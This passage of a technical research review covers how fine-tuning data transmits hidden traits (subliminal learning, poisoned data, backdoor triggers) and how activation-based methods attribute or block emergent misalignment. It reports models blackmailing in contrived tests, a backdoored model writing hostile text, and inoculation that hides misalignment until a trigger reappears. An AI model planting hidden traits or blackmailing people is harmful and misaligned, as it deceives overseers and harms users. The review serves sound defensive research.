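A simple example is a model with two parameters, $p$ and $q$, whose output on number prompts is $p+q$ and whose liking for owls is $p$. The teacher is a copy of this model with $p$ raised by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student is another copy, trained only to match the teacher's number output. Training raises its $p$ and $q$ by 0.05 each, because their gradients are equal. The student then matches the teacher's numbers exactly and gains half of the teacher's extra liking for owls. If the student were instead a model whose number output is $q-p$, training it to match the same increase would lower $p$, and it would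 like owls less.

The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it covers only small steps of plain gradient descent. It also does not directly apply to a teacher whose trait comes only from a system prompt, because that teacher's parameters are identical to the student's.

### The tokens and layers involved

One early explanation was that some number tokens are entangled with animal names, so that raising the probability of one raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they trained only on tokens without such links. They traced it instead to a small set of divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different favourite animals would predict different next tokens. If a teacher that favours cats and one that favours owls would both write 4 next, the 4 gives no evidence of which teacher wrote the list. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the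 loss eliminated the effect. They also found that early layers were important.

Long and Paulo found that the numbers don't have to come from a teacher. In their preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), students were trained on uniform random numbers, and their reported favourite animal depended on which numbers were left out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different seeds, so a filter with a fixed list of suspicious numbers would be of little use.

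Nief and colleagues found further evidence for early layers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. The researchers could switch this addition on or off at any token and in any layer. Qwen's default system prompt, used in both training and testing, begins by identifying the model as Qwen. Switching the addition on only at the word "Qwen", in the MLPs of the first half of the layers, recovered most of the preference. Switching it on everywhere except there recovered very little of it.

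### Learning to add a vector

The most complete account so far comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They propose that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations. For training prompts $x$, they define

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb E_x[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)],$$

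$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb E_x[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)],$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and "original" means the model before fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training. For students trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1.

Blank and colleagues then intervened on both vectors. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model produced the preference without fine-tuning. Resetting the fine-tuned student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half the preference. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from a prompted teacher as it wrote its lists, the lists passed on almost none of the trait. Lists written by an unprompted teacher steered with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ did pass it on.

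A cat vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of other tokens, including those in number lists, in ways that have no meaning to a reader. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves these other changes. A student can reproduce them by learning the vector, which makes it prefer cats too. The calculation behind the theorem also works for activations. If adding a vector $v$ changes the outputs by $Av$, imitating those outputs pushes the activations along $A^\top Av$, which never points away from $v$. Adding a constant vector has the same effect as changing a bias parameter, so a prompted teacher is roughly equivalent to one with slightly different parameters.

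The side effects should differ between models, which would explain why the trait rarely passes to a different model. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model with its own vector for a trait usually helped it predict lists it had written with that trait, but steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the strength of the preference produced by steering correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the preference students acquired. Students acquired no preference for four animals whose vectors never changed the model's answer. Steering worked for peacocks, and students learned that preference in ten passes through the data but not in two. Students even learned random vectors, but these produced no recognisable trait.

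These findings fit together because the vector would alter the teacher's choice of number at only some positions, which would be the divergence tokens. Nief and colleagues also found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest direction in the LoRA matrices was enough alone to recover most of the preference.

The vector is only part of the mechanism. In Qwen, adding $v_{\text{student}}$ partly reproduced the cat preference, and removing it left some of the preference. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends heavily on the system prompt, whereas a vector that the student added in every context should produce it under any prompt. The table shows how often Qwen students mentioned wolves after training at rank 8 on lists from a teacher that loved wolves. The baseline is 8.9%.

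| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student may learn to add the vector mainly when its context contains tokens that were present throughout training. This would fit both sets of results, since Blank and colleagues used the same neutral prompt whenever they measured and tested their vectors.

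### Why the effect often fails to appear

Transfer also depends on the LoRA rank. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Dolphins did not transfer at any rank tested, and none of the preferences transferred when all the parameters were trained. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student can match the teacher's digits most easily by learning an entangled solution that includes the preference. With more trainable parameters, it can presumably match the digits in other ways.

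Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three open models. Plain gradient descent also failed to transfer the trait, even when it reached a similarly low training loss. A tenth of the LoRA parameters had very large gradients, which swamped the weak signal along the vector. Adam, a close relative of the AdamW optimiser, gives such parameters smaller steps. When the researchers froze these parameters and gave the others equal scaling, the trait transferred. Another group has reported transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it.

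The two studies also disagree about Llama 3.1, where Blank and colleagues found transfer but Nief and colleagues did not. Differences in setup could explain this, since the result varies with the set of lists the teacher happens to write.

Calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" in general is too strong. Cloud and colleagues also saw it in small MLPs after a single step of plain gradient descent. Transfer was reliable in OpenAI's models too, though OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. For open language models, the evidence suggests the effect is fragile, and a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's parameters has less reason to worry about it.

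### Traits that survive filtering

Companies usually train models on useful answers, often from a different model, and filter out the ones they don't like. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, investigates why this filtering works poorly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

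In one experiment, researchers took 10,000 prompts from the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3, which lacked the traits being studied, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the answers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model doubted the date and used blackmail. With Olmo's original training answers, both traits largely disappeared. Answers from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also produced these traits less often than Gemini's did. Expressions of distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers, and became less frequent when the prompts changed.

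The researchers then looked for the answers responsible, starting with the 734 prompts for which the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. But the confusion remained when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

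If examples are deleted, the student's behaviour on similar prompts still depends on what it learns from the teacher's other answers. Replacing the answers instead trains the student directly on different behaviour. Google DeepMind compares replacement to patching an activation instead of setting it to zero. Attribution scores, even MAGIC's, have the same limit here as with repeated facts, because when several subsets each teach a trait, removing any one of them may change nothing.

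In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy tested whether the result holds for open models. Conmy used teachers and students from different families, trained with LoRA on 20,000 of the Olmo prompts. The table gives rates of blackmail and of denying documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors.

| Training data | Blackmail (Gemma 4 31B to Nemotron 3 Super) | False denials (Qwen3.5-9B to Llama 3.2-3B) |
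|---|---|---|
| None from the teacher | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Related examples deleted | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Related prompts answered by a better-behaved model | 8.7% | about 5% |

In the last row, the answers to 844 role-play prompts were replaced to reduce blackmail. To reduce the false denials, 660 prompts about China with honest answers were added, because a classifier had found only four relevant examples among the original 20,000. Both changes worked far better than deletion, but they require knowing which prompts to change or add, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance.

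Stricter filtering did not measurably reduce distress in a student model. Conmy trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on answers from Gemma 3 27B after removing 1,011 that showed any negative emotion. The student scored 0.68 on a ten-point scale of distress, less than its teacher but more than a student trained on Llama's answers. When Conmy instead removed all 1,988 answers that an automatic judge had flagged in any of three passes, the score was 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs.

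Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause of the student's distress, because it rarely crosses between model families. Conmy also tested whether the student had come to believe it was Gemma and was acting as it expected Gemma to act. After training without answers that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as distressed.

A more likely cause is ordinary generalisation from examples too mild or indirect for a filter to catch. Koghuashvili (2026) describes one case in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*. The teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for breaking a rule against them. Student models learned to make such excuses even when trained on its answers to dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. None of those answers broke a rule, so a filter for violations would have removed nothing,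 but the teacher's preference for gambles and its style of reasoning were still in the text.

Students don't always inherit their teacher's traits in ordinary distillation either. Conmy's teacher blackmailed almost every time, but when the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, its blackmail rate was at most 1%. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a report by the company CTGT, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found no inherited censorship in students trained on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on sensitive questions about China than on matched controls, but the students stayed at the level of the original American model.

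The range of prompts may explain why Conmy's students inherited censorship and CTGT's did not. Conmy's general prompts gave the teacher more chances to show how it handles politics or disputed facts than CTGT's financial calculations did. The students also differed, as Conmy's Llama was a base model with little settled behaviour as an assistant, while CTGT's models had already been trained as assistants. Such training can't be enough to prevent inheritance, since Nemotron had it and still learned to blackmail. Training the same student on each kind of prompt would help to settle the question.

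### Finding a hidden trait

A developer who doesn't know what a dataset teaches can't choose which answers to replace. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that a language model judge can often find the responsible documents when the behaviour is obvious in them, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data. They therefore use a controlled testbed called Phantom Transfer, which has one dataset from a teacher with a hidden trait and another from a clean teacher. Because they know the trait, they can check whether a method has found it. Their own method, GradDiff, identifies the trait without supervision.

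The experiments on number lists suggest looking for a hidden trait in the gradients before training and in the change in activations after it. Blank and colleagues compared the average gradients from a cat lover's lists and from ordinary lists, and found that the difference pointed weakly but consistently along the cat vector. They obtained $v_{\text{student}}$ from the change in activations. A developer could in principle use the gradient comparison to detect the trait before training the student, but would need clean data from the same kind of teacher.

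A method that works on Phantom Transfer may not work on data without any readable clues. Unlike most subliminal traits, the trait in this testbed passes between different base models, and Conmy questions whether the testbed's filters removed every reference. Text from a teacher model that favours Britain might never mention the country but still refer to rain or fish and chips. If such clues remain, a method could succeed by finding associations that a careful reader would also notice.

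A dataset that passes inspection may also have a different effect when combined with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that some data taught small models almost nothing when used alone but taught them a hidden trait when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. A developer therefore needs to check the full training mixture as well as each source.

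## Can a model's internals predict what a dataset will teach it?

Reading a dataset before fine-tuning, or having a language model read it, doesn't always reveal what it will teach. Emergent misalignment surprised people who knew what was in the data, and hidden traits leave no signs that a reader could find. The model's activations can provide further evidence. If the training examples shift them along a direction that represents flattery, the model may learn to flatter, even if no reader would have expected it. Researchers have used this idea to score training data and to change the training process. Such methods need internal access and extra computation, so they should be compared with less demanding alternatives, on datasets that weren't used to develop them.

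### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait, and a researcher can compute one from a description of the trait. For "evil", the model answers a set of questions twice, once under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once under a prompt that tells it to be helpful. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, keep only the questions for which a judge model confirms that both prompts worked. The vector at a given layer is then

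$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_+(q_i)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_-(q_i),$$

where $h_+(q_i)$ and $h_-(q_i)$ are the average activations over the tokens of the evil and helpful answers to question $q_i$. Researchers found the refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction. Since the two answers use different words, the vector may reflect typical wording as well as the trait. Nadaf's persona subspace avoids this problem by using a single response for both.

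To score a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the researcher has the original model write its own answer $y'$ and calculates the projection difference,

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the activation. The average over a dataset is a forecast of how far training will move the model along $v$. The model's own answer matters because a model learns little from text it would have written anyway. Suppose the answers in one dataset have an average projection of 5 on a flattery vector and the model's own answers to the same prompts have 4.5. In a second dataset the figures are 3 and 1. The first dataset contains more flattery, but the second should teach more of it.

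The whole calculation takes place before fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's group showed persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a chosen trait. But the researcher has to choose the trait first, and a vector for evil won't identify data that teaches a love of owls. A vector can also miss a difference in the trait it was built for, as in the experiments on false facts.

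### Attributing data to a concept

Kowal and colleagues connect persona vectors to influence functions. An ordinary influence function targets one particular answer, so it can favour examples that merely share its wording. Concept Influence replaces the answer's probability with the activation along a chosen direction, $f_v=v^\top a(x_{\text{test}};\theta)$. With the sign set so that a positive score means more of the trait,

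$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The direction can be a persona vector, a probe or an SAE feature.

Three drastic simplifications turn this formula into the projection difference. The first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores how the rest of the data constrains the parameters. The second assumes that an update moves the activations on the training and test prompts in the same way. This leaves $-v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether lowering the loss on the example would push its activations along $v$. The third simplification approximates that push by the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer. Dropping the model's own answer as well gives the score that takes the least compute, $v^\top a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

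| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Needs the fine-tuned model first |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | No |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | No |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Yes |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Yes |

The times for the last two methods exclude preparing the inverse Hessian. Both methods also take their test answers from the fine-tuned model, choosing those that show the trait most strongly. Kowal and colleagues therefore use Concept Influence to explain a result after training, and only the two scores that need less compute forecast it.

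To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half the answers in each dataset were good and half were bad, with the bad ones being extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, trained again, and had a judge model rate the result for evil or sycophancy. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples sometimes produced a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on only the selected examples.

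The low-compute scores worked well when the bad answers resembled the trait, as with extreme opinions and medical advice. They did much worse on the mathematical mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not resemble an evil answer, so its activations need not lie far along an evil direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse in other ways.

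This is a problem for any filter based on feature geometry. Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as harm spreading between neighbouring features, which suggests removing the training examples whose features lie closest to toxic ones. The vector filter is a simple version of this that uses one direction instead of many features. It should work best on examples that a careful reader would also reject. All four methods in the comparison use activations or gradients, so the experiment cannot show whether a language model reading the examples would have done as well. Such a model would have been a strong competitor on these datasets, since half the answers in each were deliberately bad.

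Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a useful result for a filter that takes a minute per thousand examples. But all the evil scores lie within two points of each other on a 100-point scale, so they give little basis for ranking the methods.

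Another experiment did not require naming the trait. The researchers gave a 33-million-parameter model a backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt made it write hostile text. They used crosscoders to find features that had changed in a way that neither the new data nor the new parameters explained alone, then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. With the best set of features, the ranking separated the backdoor examples from harmless ones with an average precision of about 0.95. The method is promising for developers who don't know what to look for, but it needs the compromised model, and the trigger and hostile text were obvious in the data.

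### Forecasts that use only outputs

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, set a standard for methods that use a model's internals to beat. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, and measured how much every other trait changed. Some of the side effects would be hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on a log-odds scale, although in people cooperation would predict less compliance.

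| Forecast of the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation with the measured effects |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Ask for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| Train for the trait with reinforcement learning | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

Claude saw a description of the experiment and the definitions of the tests. Asking the models to predict their own changes worked no better. They predicted the direction of change correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best sets of forecasts.

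None of these forecasts uses activations, but the second row is a useful baseline for persona vectors to beat. A persona vector measures how a system prompt changes a model's activations, whereas Hunter and colleagues gave the model the prompt and measured its behaviour. If a vector predicts side effects no better than this, the developer gains nothing by examining the model's activations. A fair test would compute a vector for each of the 24 traits and compare its forecasts with those in the table. Each combination of trait, model and method had only one run, so small differences between rows may be noise.

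Gradients can predict part of what a dataset will teach a model. In the study that blocked a persona subspace, Nadaf also used the original model's gradients to estimate how training on insecure code would shift its preference between misaligned and aligned answers on different groups of test questions. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual shifts. The correlation was as strong after 20 training steps as after 375, which suggests that the starting model largely determines which questions are affected. But the correlation is across questions, and Nadaf warns that it shows which answers will shift without showing which dataset will shift them. A developer choosing between datasets needs to predict the effect of each dataset.

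An effect that appears early in training might at least let a developer stop a bad run in time. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to monitor for one. The method computes trait directions in the original model, projects each checkpoint's average activation onto them, and tracks how far the model has moved along them. To compare models, it divides this movement by the size of the original activations, because that size varies about 80-fold across models.

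### A small model of refusal

Persona vectors and Concept Influence each use one direction at a time. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from many features, and calculated how each training example would change it. They trained an SAE on layer 10 of Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, where removing and adding a refusal direction had the cleanest effects. Of the SAE's 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.

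Let $X$ hold the strengths of these features on a few thousand prompts, and let $Y$ hold the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", which covers about 88% of its refusals. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, gives

$$w=U^{-1}X^\top Y,\qquad U=X^\top X+\lambda I.$$

The 75 coefficients in $w$ are the "symbolic policy". To find the influence of a training example, the researchers take one gradient step on it and measure the changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ on the same prompts. To first order, the coefficients change by

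$$\Delta w\approx U^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{\Delta X^\top Y-(\Delta X^\top X+X^\top\Delta X)\,w}_{\text{feature pathway}}+\underbrace{X^\top\Delta Y}_{\text{output pathway}}\Big].$$

The first pathway reflects changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the second reflects changes in how readily it refuses them.

Habibi and colleagues applied this to 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One refusal, of a request for a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as intended. It also strengthened refusal's link to a feature about religious and ethnic groups and weakened its link to one about copyright permission. The two kinds of example changed the religious and ethnic feature's activity about equally, but refusals did more to raise the log-probability of refusing,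 a difference that a single influence score would hide.

The better the formula describes the model, the more these details mean. The table compares the formula's accuracy at predicting refusals with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Test prompts | Formula | Always guessing the common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, natural mix | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful prompts, half refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
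| Harmful and harmless prompts | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The formula captures some, but less than half, of what determines which harmful prompts the model refuses. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions apply only to the formula and that the method cannot detect influences outside the 75 features.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Many features for harmful content have large negative coefficients, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model fails to refuse such content. Separate evidence supports this for the religious and ethnic feature, since the model refused only 32% of the prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall. But the regression has no constant term and feature strengths are never negative, so some coefficients must be negative to produce the typical predicted log-probability of around −28, whatever the features detect.

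The same design affects the feature pathway. Suppose a single feature has strength 1 on a single prompt whose log-probability of refusal is −20. Ignoring the penalty, its coefficient is −20. If an update raises the feature's strength to 1.1 without changing the log-probability, the coefficient becomes about −18. The analysis would count this as a push towards refusal, even though the model is as likely to refuse as before.

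The most practical claim is that the method can improve a training set. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on all 200 examples and on two reduced sets. For the first reduced set, an automatic rule removed 86 examples whose overall influence seemed to run against their label. For the second, people examined 48 suspicious refusals and removed 34 whose most affected features had little to do with the request or changed in the wrong direction. A judge model then classified the start of each model's answers to 200 prompts.

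| Training examples | Accuracy | Refusals that were warranted | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 94.9% | 74% |
| All 200 | 79.5% | 71.9% | 97% |
| 86 removed automatically | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96% |
| 34 removed after human review | 84.0% | 77.4% | 96% |

Human review produced the 4.5-point gain, or nine more correct answers out of 200. The automatic rule produced a gain of half a point. The original model was the most accurate by this measure, though it refused fewer harmful requests. On a larger test of 5,000 prompts, scored by the probability of "I can't", the model trained on the reviewed data scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on the full data, and also higher than the original model.

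Unnecessary refusals may have fallen simply because the model trained on fewer refusals. All 34 removed examples were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers instead of 100 of each. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a control with randomly removed examples, more random seeds, and test prompts that played no part in the selection. It would also help to have a person or a language model choose which examples to remove without seeing the features. A reader wouldn't need an SAE to question one of the training examples, a refusal to "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English".

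### Changing the training itself

An internal direction can be useful even if it is a poor forecaster, because a developer can stop training from strengthening it. Preventative steering, which Chen's group also proposed, does this by an odd route. It adds the unwanted persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning,

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v,$$

and takes it away afterwards. Suppose a model could predict the bad training answers best if its activations lay 3 units along the evil direction, and they start at 0. Ordinary training would move them to 3. If steering supplies the 3 units from outside, the training data put no further pressure on the parameters to move that way, and the activations return to 0 when the steering ends. Steering away from the trait during training does the opposite, as Drake and Eberstadt found.

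Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with simpler defences on Qwen2.5-7B. One was to mix in 5% good examples from a general collection. They chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. This selection uses the models' losses, not their activations. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage for questions in the field of the training data.

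| Bad training data | No defence | Preventative steering | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Preventative steering reduced broad misalignment by 96.6% on average, and the selected examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure comes from one run, so this is close to a tie. Steering left answers more coherent, but on three datasets it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour. Narrow behaviour such as giving bad legal advice is also undesirable, but measuring it shows whether a defence blocks the learning of the behaviour itself or only its spread. The selected examples blocked only the spread. The misaligned models used to choose them had not been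 trained on the dataset under test, so the method works on unseen data.

On harmless tasks, steering did no damage in supervised fine-tuning, and it raised scores on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it failed in reinforcement learning. Training on school mathematics normally raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the evil vector added the model ended at 66%, or at 38% when the vector was stronger. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, and steering makes those answers worse.

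A system prompt can do the same job as the vector. In inoculation prompting, the developer instructs the model during training to misbehave and drops the instruction afterwards, so training does less to make the model bad by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recommends this over steering because it is simpler, requiring changes only to the prompts. It was weaker in Kaczér and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, where it reduced broad misalignment from legal advice only from 25.3% to 16.5%, but it worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model.

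*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the more serious problem that such defences can hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. It cites a small study by Bejjani in which the inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also triggered it most effectively when they reappeared. Preventative steering could have a similar weakness, since the model also learns its bad answers with the trait supplied from outside. The paper did not test preventative steering, on the grounds that developers do not commonly use it in production.

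Another method, concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025), finds directions associated with the unwanted behaviour and removes them from the activations throughout training, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. It reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold, and the model still learned its task, which Nadaf's did not.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise movement in one direction only. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and looked for SAE features that had changed. They kept features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. In later training runs they added the penalty

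$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{orig}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{orig}}-z_k)^2\Big],$$

where $z_k$ is a feature's strength in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ its strength in the original. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. Any other change costs nothing.

The features found with financial advice also worked when the researchers trained on bad advice in other fields and on vulnerable code. Across six fields, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that the internal mechanism behind broad misbehaviour is partly separate from the one behind the narrow behaviour. It also tests the features on new data, but the test is fairly easy because the datasets share a common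 origin and all teach the model to give bad answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method balances safety and performance better than preventative steering or inoculation.

Misalignment returned when training went on for much longer, even with the penalty in place. Activation patching suggested that the longer training had bypassed the blocked features through other features or other layers.

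## What is gained and lost by studying the whole chain?

The features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised seem to have carried most of the data's effect on misalignment early in training and less of it later. Researchers can measure this share only by changing the data and controlling the mechanism in the same experiment. This takes more work than studying one link and adds new errors, so it is worth doing only for questions that separate studies cannot answer.

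### The mechanism's share of an effect

Consider again the model that began to flatter its users after fine-tuning on customer-service conversations. Let $D$ be 0 for the old data and 1 for the new data, $M$ the average activity of a feature for praise, and $Y$ a flattery score. In the simplest model, all the effects are linear:

$$M=m_0+aD,\qquad Y=y_0+cD+bM.$$

Substituting for $M$ shows that changing the data raises $Y$ by $c+ab$, or

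$$\text{total effect}=\text{direct effect}+(\text{data}\to\text{mechanism})\times(\text{mechanism}\to\text{behaviour}).$$

If the new data raise the feature's activity by 0.5, and each unit of activity raises flattery by 0.4, the route through the feature contributes 0.2. If the data also raise flattery by 0.3 in other ways, then

$$0.3+0.5\times0.4=0.5,$$

and the feature carries 0.2 out of 0.5, or 40%. "Direct" means only that this part of the effect does not pass through the praise feature. It may pass through ten other features that nobody has examined.

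Because the two links multiply, a feature that shifts a lot can still have little effect on behaviour. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that the size of a persona feature's shift did not predict its steering effect. The two routes can also cancel. If the direct effect were −0.2, the total would be zero, and a test of the model's outputs would find no change. But the praise feature would still be more active, and later training that weakened the opposing route could make the flattery appear.

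The share has a single value only if the effects simply add up. Suppose the new data also make the model respond more strongly to the feature, which adds a term $0.4DM$ to $Y$, and let $m_0$ be zero. The total effect is then 0.7. Blocking, which holds the feature at its old level in the new model, removes 0.4 of this, or 57%. Steering, which raises the feature to its new level in the old model, adds only 0.2, or 29%. The two experiments can therefore give different shares even when both work perfectly, so anyone who claims that a feature "carries 57% of the effect" should state which experiment produced the number.

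### Two strong links without a chain

One study might show that a dataset strengthens a feature, and another that the feature controls a behaviour. Together, these findings don't establish that the dataset changes the behaviour through the feature, because the data may strengthen the feature only on prompts where the feature doesn't affect the behaviour. In the example below, half the prompts are about code and half are ordinary conversation.

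| Prompts | Data's effect on the feature | Feature's effect on the behaviour | Effect through the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The averages are the same as in the flattery example, and multiplying them gives 0.2, but the feature carries nothing. In general,

$$\overline{ab}=\bar a\,\bar b+\operatorname{Cov}(a,b),$$

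and here the covariance is −0.2. If both effects occurred on the same half of the prompts, the true figure would be 0.4, twice the product of the averages.

The data may also strengthen a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour. Suppose the strength of the behaviour equals that of the stronger mechanism, $Y=\max(M_1,M_2)$, and the new data raise both mechanisms from 0.2 to 0.7. Studies of $M_1$ would find that the data strengthen it and that strengthening it in the old model produces the behaviour. But holding $M_1$ at 0.2 in the new model leaves $Y$ at 0.7, and so does holding only $M_2$ at 0.2. Testing the mechanisms one at a time would therefore suggest that neither contributes to the effect, even though together they account for all of it.

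Researchers can find out by changing the data while holding the mechanism fixed. In both of these examples, the data's effect would stay the same size. Nadaf's persona-subspace experiment used this method, but the retraining experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* did not.

### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to its probable source.

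Their tool resembles a sparse autoencoder that uses sentences instead of features. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training lowers

$$\mathbb E\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$
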